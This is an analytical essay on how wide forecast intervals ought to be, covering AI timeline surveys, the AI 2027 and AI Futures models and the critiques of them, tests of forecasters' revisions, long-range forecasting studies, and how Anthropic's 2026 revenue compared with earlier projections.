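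*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 289 machine-learning researchers that used the same two wordings and the same kind of curve, but pooled the answers by taking the median of the curves' parameters. Its 50% point was 2060. A difference between the two surveys' results can therefore come from the pooling method as well as from the researchers' opinions.

### What "never" does to an interval

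Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the AI Impacts method cannot represent a belief that the event may never happen. When asked when the chance would reach 90%, people with that belief could only enter a very large number, and some did. The median answer for all tasks was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by asking separately whether most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. As noted earlier, the median expert gave an 80% chance and quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. To count as AGI, a system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

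The expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and the range from 2039 to 2065 is a 50% interval that assumes it does. Without that assumption, the chance that AGI arrives between those years is 50% of 80%, or 40%. The chance that it arrives by 2039 is 20%, so the expert's unconditional 60% interval runs from 2039 to 2100.

Dividing the level of any quantile in the unconditional forecast by the chance that the event happens at all gives the matching percentile of the conditional forecast. The table shows these percentiles.

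| Chance of AGI before 2100 | For the 10th percentile, read | For the median, read | For the 90th percentile, read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10th | 50th | 90th |
| 95% | 10.5th | 53rd | 95th |
| 80% | 12.5th | 62.5th | none before 2100 |
| 60% | 17th | 83rd | none before 2100 |

Doubt about whether AGI will arrive hardly changes the lower end of the interval, but it moves the median considerably later. Once the doubt exceeds 10%, the upper end of an 80% interval no longer falls within the century. A forecaster who publishes only dates that assume AGI will arrive therefore leaves out most of the late side of the interval.

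The other 20% covers "never", arrival after 2100, and cases in which AGI exists but most panellists deny it. The quartiles appear to be medians of the experts' own quartiles. If so, they leave out most of the disagreement that the averaged AI Impacts curve includes, and the two surveys' intervals would not be comparable in width even if the surveys had asked about the same event.

A panel's answer isn't always a probability. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, said the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. A commenter objected that this misreported the survey, which had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone who expects 23% of panellists to choose it may see almost no chance that most of them will. The institute later corrected the wording in its full report. The AGI question doesn't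 have this flaw, because it asks for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree.

### Distance divided by speed

A model produces a date from two quantities:

**time until arrival = remaining distance / speed of progress**

If a forecasting model uses METR's task time horizon, the distance to advanced AI is the number of doublings still needed. Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considered reliable in mid-2026, and that advanced AI requires 2,000 hours, about a working year. The distance is then about seven doublings, which would take 28 to 49 months at four to seven months each.

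But nobody knows how long a time horizon advanced AI requires. The table adds thresholds of a working month and ten working years.

| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 20,000 hours | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months |

The full range is now 13 to 72 months. If the threshold and the doubling time are independent, their distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and their ranges are 80% intervals, then this full range contains about 90% of the probability, and the 80% interval for the date is about 17 to 59 months. The full range contains more than 80% because both inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once.

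Most of this width comes from uncertainty about the threshold, so a better estimate of the trend would barely narrow the interval. Even if the forecaster knew that the doubling time was exactly 5.3 months, the middle of its range, the 80% interval would shrink only to about 18 to 54 months.

The time needed to reach a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress, so uncertainty about speed stretches the late side of the interval more than the early side, as in the earlier example of a quantity that doubles about twice a year. If progress might stop before the threshold, some of the probability moves to "never", which has the same effect on the upper end of the interval as in LEAP's forecast.

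### The model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project used this kind of calculation for its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Each simulation drew a value for most of the uncertain parameters from a range a forecaster had chosen, then calculated a date. Thousands of such dates form a distribution, and its quantiles give the interval.

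A simulated interval includes only the uncertainty that someone puts into the simulation. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a detailed review by a pseudonymous computational physicist, makes this one of its main complaints. Every simulation started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR had published wide error bars for that figure.

The larger problem was the shape of the curve. Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then form a shrinking series with a finite sum. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. On this curve, any threshold at all arrives within 45 months, from any starting point. A Reddit user cut the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36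 doublings, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. (The median did move, to 2035, because other simulations used other curves.)

This assumption makes intervals narrower as well as earlier. In the 16-hour example, having each doubling take 10% less time than the one before changes the full range from 13–72 months to about 12–46, because the extra doublings needed to reach a high threshold take little time. Every simulation used 10%, although this was one of the most important numbers in the model. At 5%, the limit of 45 months becomes 90, and at 20% it becomes 22.5.

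To show how little the data constrain the curve, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's measurements. The table gives the date when each curve reaches the thresholds the two main forecasters chose, 1.5 months and 10 years of human work.

| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% faster | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve, with one forecaster's central values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
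| The fast pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The long-run pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The table gives a range of scenarios, since titotal endorsed none of the curves and assigned them no probabilities. It shows that the choice of curve can matter more than the choice of threshold, even though the thresholds differ by a factor of 80.

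The group's preferred model added a step in which AI first had to match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. The write-up fitted a curve to past scores and gave an 80% interval of early 2026 to early 2027 for when AI would reach that level. The simulations instead used ranges based on the forecasters' own judgment, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Eli Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for a co-author.

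Lifland replied in the comments, also speaking for Daniel Kokotajlo. They accepted several errors, paid titotal a $500 reward and agreed to make clear that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement. They defended that adjustment, and the use of judgement for unmeasured factors in general, arguing that a model without those factors would be worse. They also found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than theirs, because they thought going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks was probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They maintained that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility, and Lifland's updated models put the probability at about 25–40%.

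Judgement probably improved Lifland's own forecast. The fitted curve depended on a maximum score that the forecasters had to guess, so its one-year interval was far too narrow, and Lifland's was about five times as wide. But the same reasoning counts against the fixed 10%, because a number that comes from judgement needs a range at least as much as one that comes from data. Lifland had already added a range for the 10% in an update published shortly before the critique.

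The two sides also disagreed about how much AI already speeds up AI research. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI's help made progress in 2025 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated only 3–30%. Lifland answered that the speed-up seemed reasonable but that they hadn't examined this part of the critique in depth. In December 2025 the group replaced the model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put full coding automation about 3–5 years later than the old one had, in significant part because it assumed less speed-up before that point. The same people, mostly using the same kind of evidence, moved the central date by several years in eight months, so an interval calculated from any single version left out a lot of uncertainty.

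### The AI Futures Model in August 2026

The current model forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it meant losing its human software engineers. The model simulates how fast AI capability grows, including the feedback from AI that helps with AI research. The forecast also depends on the level of capability an Automated Coder requires. Until recently the model used the task time horizon to set that level, but the AI Futures Project now considers the time horizon a weak guide, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have or whether any finite value would be enough.

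The August update added two other ways to set the level. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much annualized revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster a company's software engineers work with AI than without it.

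A simplified version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and five months for each doubling of uplift minus 1 (which is zero when AI provides no help). Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time, using other figures from the update.

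| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | 4.2 | 21 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Each doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |

The choice of threshold now affects the date much less than it does with time horizons, which is an improvement, but much of the uncertainty has moved to the starting point, today's uplift. A survey of Anthropic's employees gives an average uplift of 4, which is probably an overestimate. Kokotajlo's lower bound is roughly 1.04, from a METR study that METR thinks is biased downward. A realistic interval for today's uplift would be narrower than 1.04 to 4, but the date would still vary by many months across it.

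Each author sets a range for every parameter and a weight for each of the three methods. The model combines the methods as a weighted mixture, so a method with a weight of 50% supplies half of the simulated dates. The combined interval is wider than a typical method's interval when the methods disagree, and about as wide when they agree. Agreement alone doesn't make it any narrower than that, so anyone who thinks agreement justifies more confidence has to narrow the interval by hand.

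### One author narrows, another widens

Kokotajlo narrowed the model's interval slightly because all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. A comparison with *AI 2027* also supported narrowing it. Progress had run at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

Averaging three equally good estimates reduces the error to 58% of each one's if their errors are independent, but only to 93% if the errors are correlated at 0.8. The case for narrowing the interval therefore depends on how independent the methods are. All three use the same simulation of how fast capability grows, so an error in it shifts all three estimates together. The same people also chose the parameters. They concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland did see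 the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

The closeness of the dates is a little suspicious. If each method had an 80% interval five years wide, with independent, bell-shaped errors, the earliest and latest of the three central dates would differ by more than three years on average. If they differ by only a few months, either the intervals are too wide or the methods aren't independent. Dependence is likelier, given how much the methods share. Kokotajlo's three central estimates for uplift also lead to the spring of 2028, very close to his mid-2028 median in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That earlier forecast may have been right, but it may equally have influenced the estimates.

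Brendan Halstead, a co-author, instead lowered the model's probabilities for the arrival of the Automated Coder, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. His figures are about what you would get by allowing a one-in-eight chance that the model is badly wrong and the Automated Coder arrives after 2035. Multiplying the model's probabilities by seven-eighths gives about 61% and 79%.

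One in eight seems modest for a model whose predecessor the group had replaced within a year. Lifland made a similar adjustment in 2025, moving the median for the superhuman coder from the model's December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. By August 2026 Lifland thought the later date looked more accurate. Halstead's change is therefore better supported than Kokotajlo's, although it widens only the late side of the interval. Unknown errors can also make a model's forecast too late, and Halstead mentions some reasons to expect faster progress, such as higher spending on computing power than in the model's inputs.

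Both authors' probabilities assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group made this assumption explicit in August. Before then, some authors had been assuming it and others hadn't thought much about it. A forecast of the actual arrival date also has to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. For example, a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays the Automated Coder past 2035 would lower Halstead's probability that it arrives by January 2035 from 80% to 64%.

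## Can an interval for a distant date be tested early?

In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave an 80% interval of mid-2027 to 2085 for the arrival of the Automated Coder. If the Automated Coder never arrives, nobody will know that the interval missed until 2085. Anyone who has to act on the forecast before then can only use indirect evidence from the forecaster's revisions to the interval, nearer milestones, comparisons of events with a detailed scenario, and the forecaster's short-run accuracy.

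### How much a forecast should move

A coherent forecaster can't expect to revise a probability in a known direction. If you say 30% today and expect to say 40% next month, you should say 40% now. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a rule from this for the total amount of revision. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero once the answer is clear. For a coherent forecaster, the two are linked:

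**average total movement = p(1 − p) at the start − average p(1 − p) at the end**

A probability that starts at 0.3 should therefore have an average movement of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 by the time the question resolves. Suppose the forecaster learns nothing until the answer arrives. In 30% of cases the probability jumps to 1, a squared change of 0.49, and in 70% it drops to 0, a squared change of 0.09. The average is 0.21. If an early hint first moves the forecast to either 0.6 or 0, with equal probability, the squared changes still add up to 0.21 on average.

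Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. Those who revised a lot on one event also tended to revise a lot on others, so the test seems to measure a lasting habit. A forecaster's revisions on short questions may therefore help a reader judge the same person's revisions to a forecast for a distant date.

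A single history of revisions can rarely prove anything. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the average movement is 0.25, but Augenblick and Rabin can only rule out totals above about 2.07 at the usual 5% level. Too little movement is even harder to establish. Suppose a politician will win unless they make a gaffe before election day. Each quiet day raises the chance of winning slightly, so the forecast can rise gradually from 50% to 100% with almost no movement by this measure. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes about 12 questions that start at 50%.

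Excess movement can also have more than one cause. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Much AI news is weak evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, so someone who shifts a forecast after every new model may be overreacting, even if the original interval was wide enough.

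### Revisions to the Automated Coder forecasts

Most published revisions to AI timelines are changes in a median, which the test can't use directly. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of mean forecasts, however erratic, could come from a coherent forecaster if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. The stated interval indicates how wide that spread is, which makes a test possible because the squared changes in the mean should, on average, add up to the fall in the forecast's variance.

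Suppose a forecaster gives a bell-shaped 80% interval three years wide. Its variance is about 1.4 (in squared years). A revision of a year and a half, squared, is 2.25, which is more than the forecaster should expect the squares of all revisions to total. If the interval is ten years wide, the variance is about 15, enough for six such revisions. Large, frequent revisions are therefore a warning sign for a narrow interval and fairly normal for a wide one.

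In April 2026, about three months after publishing its new model, the AI Futures Project moved its Automated Coder forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

Lifland's forecast moved little compared with the width of the stated interval. In December, the 10th percentile for an Automated Coder was mid-2027 and the median was mid-2032. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, the chance of one by mid-2030 was about 34%, and it rose to 50% in April. The squared change is 0.026, which is 11% of the total a coherent forecaster should expect on that question, and it happened in about 6% of the time available. That is somewhat fast, but one strong quarter for coding agents could easily explain it.

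Kokotajlo's revision is harder to judge from the medians. It amounted to about 10% of the expected movement if he had given mid-2028 a 35% chance in December, and 56% if he had given it 20%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had previously moved their AGI medians later. According to a history from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's went from 2027 to December 2030 between January 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026. In April 2026 both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. Medians normally move somewhat later as time passes without AGI. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, a coherent median moves one year later for every year that passes without it. Kokotajlo's moved nearly four years in one year, so the passage of time explains only a small part of the change.

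The AI Futures Project reported that switching to a new model in December 2025 moved its dates for full coding automation more than new data did. A coherent interval should already allow for such corrections.

Lifland has the longest run of revisions in one direction. In 2021 Lifland gave a little over a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. By July 2022 the figure was about 20%, and by mid-2024 Lifland's median for AGI was 2035, which implies roughly 50% by 2036. A coherent forecast that starts at 10% has at most a one-in-five chance of reaching 50%, because half of the forecasts that reach 50% should come true. Lifland's revisions were somewhat unlikely for a calibrated forecaster, but not unlikely enough to show a fault, and the definition of the milestone may have changed. Kokotajlo's revisions add little independent evidence, since the two worked together and saw the same news.

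### Nearer milestones

Surveys about advanced AI often also ask when AI will manage easier tasks, and those forecasts can be checked sooner. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 experts about 32 milestones, including folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and found that the experts' medians had been too early for six milestones and too late for six others.

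The experts had also given an 80% interval for each milestone, which Alexander calls a 90% interval. He found only one miss. AI still couldn't beat the best human Angry Birds players, though the experts had been 90% sure it would by then.

One miss in 32 is limited evidence of good calibration, because most of the intervals were still open. By Alexander's count, AI had reached 11 of the milestones, all inside their intervals. Angry Birds was the one miss, so 11 of the 12 settled intervals were hits. A calibrated forecaster giving independent 80% intervals would do at least that well about 27% of the time, so the result is consistent with good calibration but doesn't prove it. Alexander also wrote in 2023 that the experts' errors had been small. That is no longer true, because AI has since proved theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and the experts' median date for that was 2066.

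Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different experts, and the results were much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023. All nine came before the new survey's median dates, and eight came before the year by which the experts had given them a 10% chance. AI had reached three of the nine before the survey began. One of those three was winning at poker, which a program did in 2019 but the experts expected in 2027.

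Eight misses out of nine exaggerates the failure, because it counts only the milestones that arrived early. It is fairer to count all 32 milestones, of which about three should have arrived before their 10% year if the forecasts were calibrated. Eight did, or at least five out of 29 if we exclude the three that AI had already reached. The misses were also far from independent, because ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five of the milestones at once. The experts' median forecasts for those five had been four to ten years away.

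Alexander attributes this to experts naming a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. If AI first manages a hard but feasible task in 2022, someone who always says "six years" is right when asked in 2016 and wrong when asked again in 2022. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical median moved three years later, halfway between the six years this explanation would predict and the zero expected if forecasts were stable. The order in which the 2022 experts expected AI to reach the milestones also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at about 0.1 to 0.2.

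The good result from 2016 may therefore have depended on when the first big wave of progress happened to arrive. Even if it reflected real skill, it would be weak evidence that the experts' dates for advanced AI were accurate, because those dates were decades further away and shifted by 77 years depending on how the question was worded.

### Pace against a scenario

Readers can check a detailed scenario against events every few months. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates the speed of AI progress as a percentage of the pace in *AI 2027*. The overall figure was about 65% in February 2026, and in August the group put it at roughly 70–90%.

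In the scenario, coding was fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months, until late 2027. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the date to mid-2028.

The pace depends heavily on how the graders combine the results. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58–66% in February, while the mean and median over the individual predictions were 75% and 84%. The graders prefer the category averages because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Without the later adjustment, the range from 58% to 84% corresponds to dates from May 2027 to April 2028.

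Individual scores also depend on judgement. METR's 80% time horizon was at 104% of the pace of one trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace of the originally published trajectory, which contained an error. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was very low. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The speed-up may have grown at a reasonable rate from a lower level.

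The group is grading its own work, so an outside check is useful. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, by someone with no connection to the group, gives each prediction a status such as "ahead", "on track" or "behind", and lists the evidence for and against it. But it also uses the group's grading as a reference point, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

A pace below 100% of the scenario's doesn't count against the authors' forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, so progress should be slower about four times in five. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the scenario. Reaching it in 2030 would take a constant pace of a little over a third of the scenario's. So far, progress has been slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland's median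 implied, which is well within what the authors considered likely.

This comparison can show that a forecast is centred too early or too late, but it hardly tests the width, because the predictions together give only one estimate of the overall pace. The scatter between the predictions is a little more informative about the width. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, instead of to the predicted 85%. Anyone forecasting a single quantity would have needed a much wider interval than the overall pace suggests. If the scenario had included an 80% interval for each of the 15 predictions, readers could have begun to measure coverage within a year.

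Progress may also not continue at its early pace. In *AI 2027*, most of the progress happens in 2027, when AI takes over AI research. A forecaster can be right about the two years before 2027 and still be wrong by decades about what follows.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

If the people who were most accurate about the near future also agreed about the distant future, that would be a reason to trust their long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for this pattern in its 2022 tournament by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

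Part of the reason may be that the short-run questions didn't separate good forecasters from weaker ones very well. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The questions covered climate technology, biological weapons and other subjects as well as AI, so someone who understood AI unusually well could still have had an average score. The institute compared accuracy with beliefs about risk, not with dates for advanced AI or the width of anyone's intervals.

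The result still makes it hard to defend a forecast for a distant date by citing the forecaster's short-run record. More evidence will come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Old forecasts from other fields could show how accurate people's long-range intervals usually are, but few are precise enough to grade. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that we can learn little from them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and many of their statements were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use "between 1972 and 1988",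 but they gave no probability for that range and didn't define "reliable". As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises later checked the forecasts.

The best exception comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in 1988 and 1997 asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely certain events were within 5, 10 and 25 years. People make the same kind of forecasts about AI timelines. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded the forecasts once the 25 years were up, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. The table shows their average Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

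| Event within 25 years | How often it happened | Specialists | Others | Always forecasting the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country declares that it has nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| A country's borders change or a region secedes | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Both groups' forecasts were more accurate than always predicting the average rate, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Across all three horizons, the stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about five percentage points.

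So people can be well calibrated 25 years ahead, at least on some questions. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and 65% of the answers were zero. Only 47 people took part, and they spent about a minute on each country. Countries had also acquired nuclear weapons and changed their borders many times before, unlike the arrival of advanced AI, which nobody has seen.

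The study also suggests a check that readers can make as soon as a forecast appears, before any outcomes are known. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the yearly risk stays constant, it has a 41% chance of happening in 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later probabilities by less than a constant yearly risk would imply. An AI forecast with the same mistake would put too little probability on the middle decades, though a forecaster may have good reasons to expect the yearly chance of advanced AI to change.

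Accuracy also fell about 2.5 times as fast with the horizon for borders, where specialists had no advantage, as for nuclear weapons, where they did. In the 2022 tournament, specialists were no better than superforecasters on short-run questions in their own fields. If accuracy generally falls faster where specialists have no advantage, it will fall quickly in those fields too, but two subjects are weak evidence for that pattern.

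## How have intervals for AI company revenue held up?

AI companies report revenue every few months, so anyone can check a revenue forecast much sooner than a forecast of advanced AI. But few revenue forecasts are intervals, and companies usually give a target or a pair of scenarios. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known range, but he doesn't seem to have given a probability for it.

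### Amodei's cone

On 3 December 2025, Amodei spoke of a "cone of uncertainty" in an interview at a New York Times conference. The newspaper published the interview as DealBook Summit's *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I. Bubble 'Concerns'*. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he said that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $8–10 billion by the end of 2025, and that he didn't know whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*, an unsigned summary, adds that he mentioned extrapolating the pattern to $100 billion but said he didn't believe it.

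Accounts of the interview don't specify whether "revenue" meant annualized revenue (the run rate) or revenue earned in the calendar year. Two months later, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei went through the same series, called it annualized revenue, and said that another tenfold rise would bring it to $100 billion "at the end of 2026". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also described its tenfold growth in terms of run-rate revenue.

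PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. Calendar revenue for 2025 was therefore below $5.6 billion, so Amodei's $8–10 billion figure must have been a run rate.

The accounts give no probability for the $20–50 billion range. Amodei mentioned a "10th percentile scenario" when explaining how much computing power Anthropic buys, but he didn't say what revenue would be in that scenario. Treating $20–50 billion as an 80% interval is therefore an assumption.

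### How the cone fared

Anthropic's run rate reached the bottom of the cone in about three months. It had passed $19 billion by early March (The Decoder, *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*). In April the company announced a run rate above $30 billion (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* gives the figures for May and July. Press reports in November put the run rate at about $81 billion.

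| 2026 | Reported run rate | Run rate if growth from $9 billion had been a steady tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | $12 billion |
| Early March | $19 billion | $13 billion |
| Early April | $30 billion | $17 billion |
| May | $47 billion | $22 billion |
| End of July | $65 billion | $35 billion |
| November | $81 billion | $67 billion |

The run rate rose above the top of the cone between May and the end of July. It would have to fall by more than a third in December to end the year inside it.

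Calendar-year revenue comes much closer to the range. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The third quarter accounted for $17 billion of that, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue for the year would stay within $50 billion only if the fourth quarter came in slightly below the third. At the run rate reported in November, the fourth quarter would bring in about $20 billion and the year about $53 billion, which is just outside the range.

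The interval score depends heavily on the definition. The table treats $20–50 billion as an 80% interval and calculates the score in doublings, as in the example of Dana and Emil. It also includes a $10–100 billion interval for comparison, which has the same centre on a logarithmic scale and runs from no growth to another tenfold rise.

| Meaning of "revenue" | Outcome | Score for $20–50 billion | Score for $10–100 billion |
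|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate | about $81 billion | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Calendar year | about $53 billion | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Amodei almost certainly meant the run rate, so the first row is the fairer test, and the wider interval scores much better there.

It matters as much that Amodei gave no probability for his range of $20–50 billion. If his distribution was bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and the range was an 80% interval, a run rate of $81 billion or more had less than one chance in 200. If the range was a 50% interval, the chance was about one in 12, and the miss would be ordinary bad luck.

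### Simple extrapolation came closer

The extrapolation that Amodei rejected was a better forecast than the middle of his range. It gives a run rate of $100 billion, which is 23% above the November figure, while the middle of his range, about $32 billion, is too low by a factor of 2.6. Extrapolation also does well for calendar-year revenue, since ten times the roughly $5 billion of 2025 is close to the likely total for 2026.

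Even the random-walk formula for growing quantities would have worked. From run rates of $100 million, $1 billion and $9 billion, it gives an 80% interval of about $65–113 billion for the end of 2026. But that interval is narrow only because the two yearly growth factors, 10 and 9, happened to be almost equal, and the figures behind them are rounded. A σ estimated from two changes is unreliable, since the formula would have given $34–212 billion if the run rate at the end of 2024 had been $800 million instead of $1 billion.

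This is only one outcome, and it depended on when growth slowed. Anthropic's run rate rose fivefold from the end of 2025 to May, but only 1.7-fold from May to November. If the slower pace had begun in early March, the run rate would now be about $40 billion, inside the cone, and extrapolation would look naive. Survivorship bias also makes extrapolation look better, since few people would write about projections for a start-up that grew tenfold for two years and then stalled.

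Amodei may also have been giving a cautious figure for planning rather than what he actually expected. In a July 2025 interview, he called himself "very conservative" and expected growth to slow (The Singju Post, 2025). In February he guessed that growth would slow "somewhat this year", although Anthropic had added a few billion dollars of revenue in January.

The forecast to grade is Amodei's December statement that he didn't believe in $100 billion, not his account in June. In June he told Emily Chang of Bloomberg, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had planned for and expected tenfold yearly growth in computing power. Revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter alone, a pace of about 80-fold a year, so someone who read only that interview would conclude that growth had beaten a forecast of tenfold. But in February he had told Patel that the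 computing power Anthropic had bought wouldn't cover a full tenfold rise.

### Anthropic's projections to investors

Anthropic has also given investors projections for later years. The table combines them with the cone.

| Date | Year forecast | Projection | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2027 | $12 billion (base case), $34.5 billion (high case) | Calendar revenue probably passed the high case in October 2026 |
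| August 2025 | 2026 | up to $26 billion | Exceeded |
| November 2025 | 2028 | up to $70 billion | The run rate is already higher |
| December 2025 | 2026 | $20–50 billion | Run rate far above, calendar revenue probably just above |
| August 2026 | 2028 | $190–200 billion | Open |

The August 2025 figure comes from Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. Every projection that can now be judged was too low, whereas the small firms in Bloom and colleagues' survey overestimated their future revenue on average. The high case from February 2025 has fared worst. If Anthropic keeps its November run rate through 2027, it will earn more than twice the high case and nearly seven times the base case.

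The $12–34.5 billion range was a scenario range with no stated probability and no low case. The planner may have thought the chance that revenue would exceed the high case was 2% or 30%, so we can't tell from the outcome whether anyone was overconfident.

A company also has reasons to publish a projection other than its median forecast, since a high one attracts investors and a low one is easy to beat. If Anthropic deliberately chose cautious figures, the misses result from that choice rather than from mistaken beliefs about revenue.

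The range of $190–200 billion for 2028 is much more likely to be one central projection with some rounding than an 80% interval. Its upper end is only 5% above its lower end, which would be far too narrow for revenue two years away. In the random-walk example, the start-up's interval had to extend by a factor of 2.8 either way over two years.

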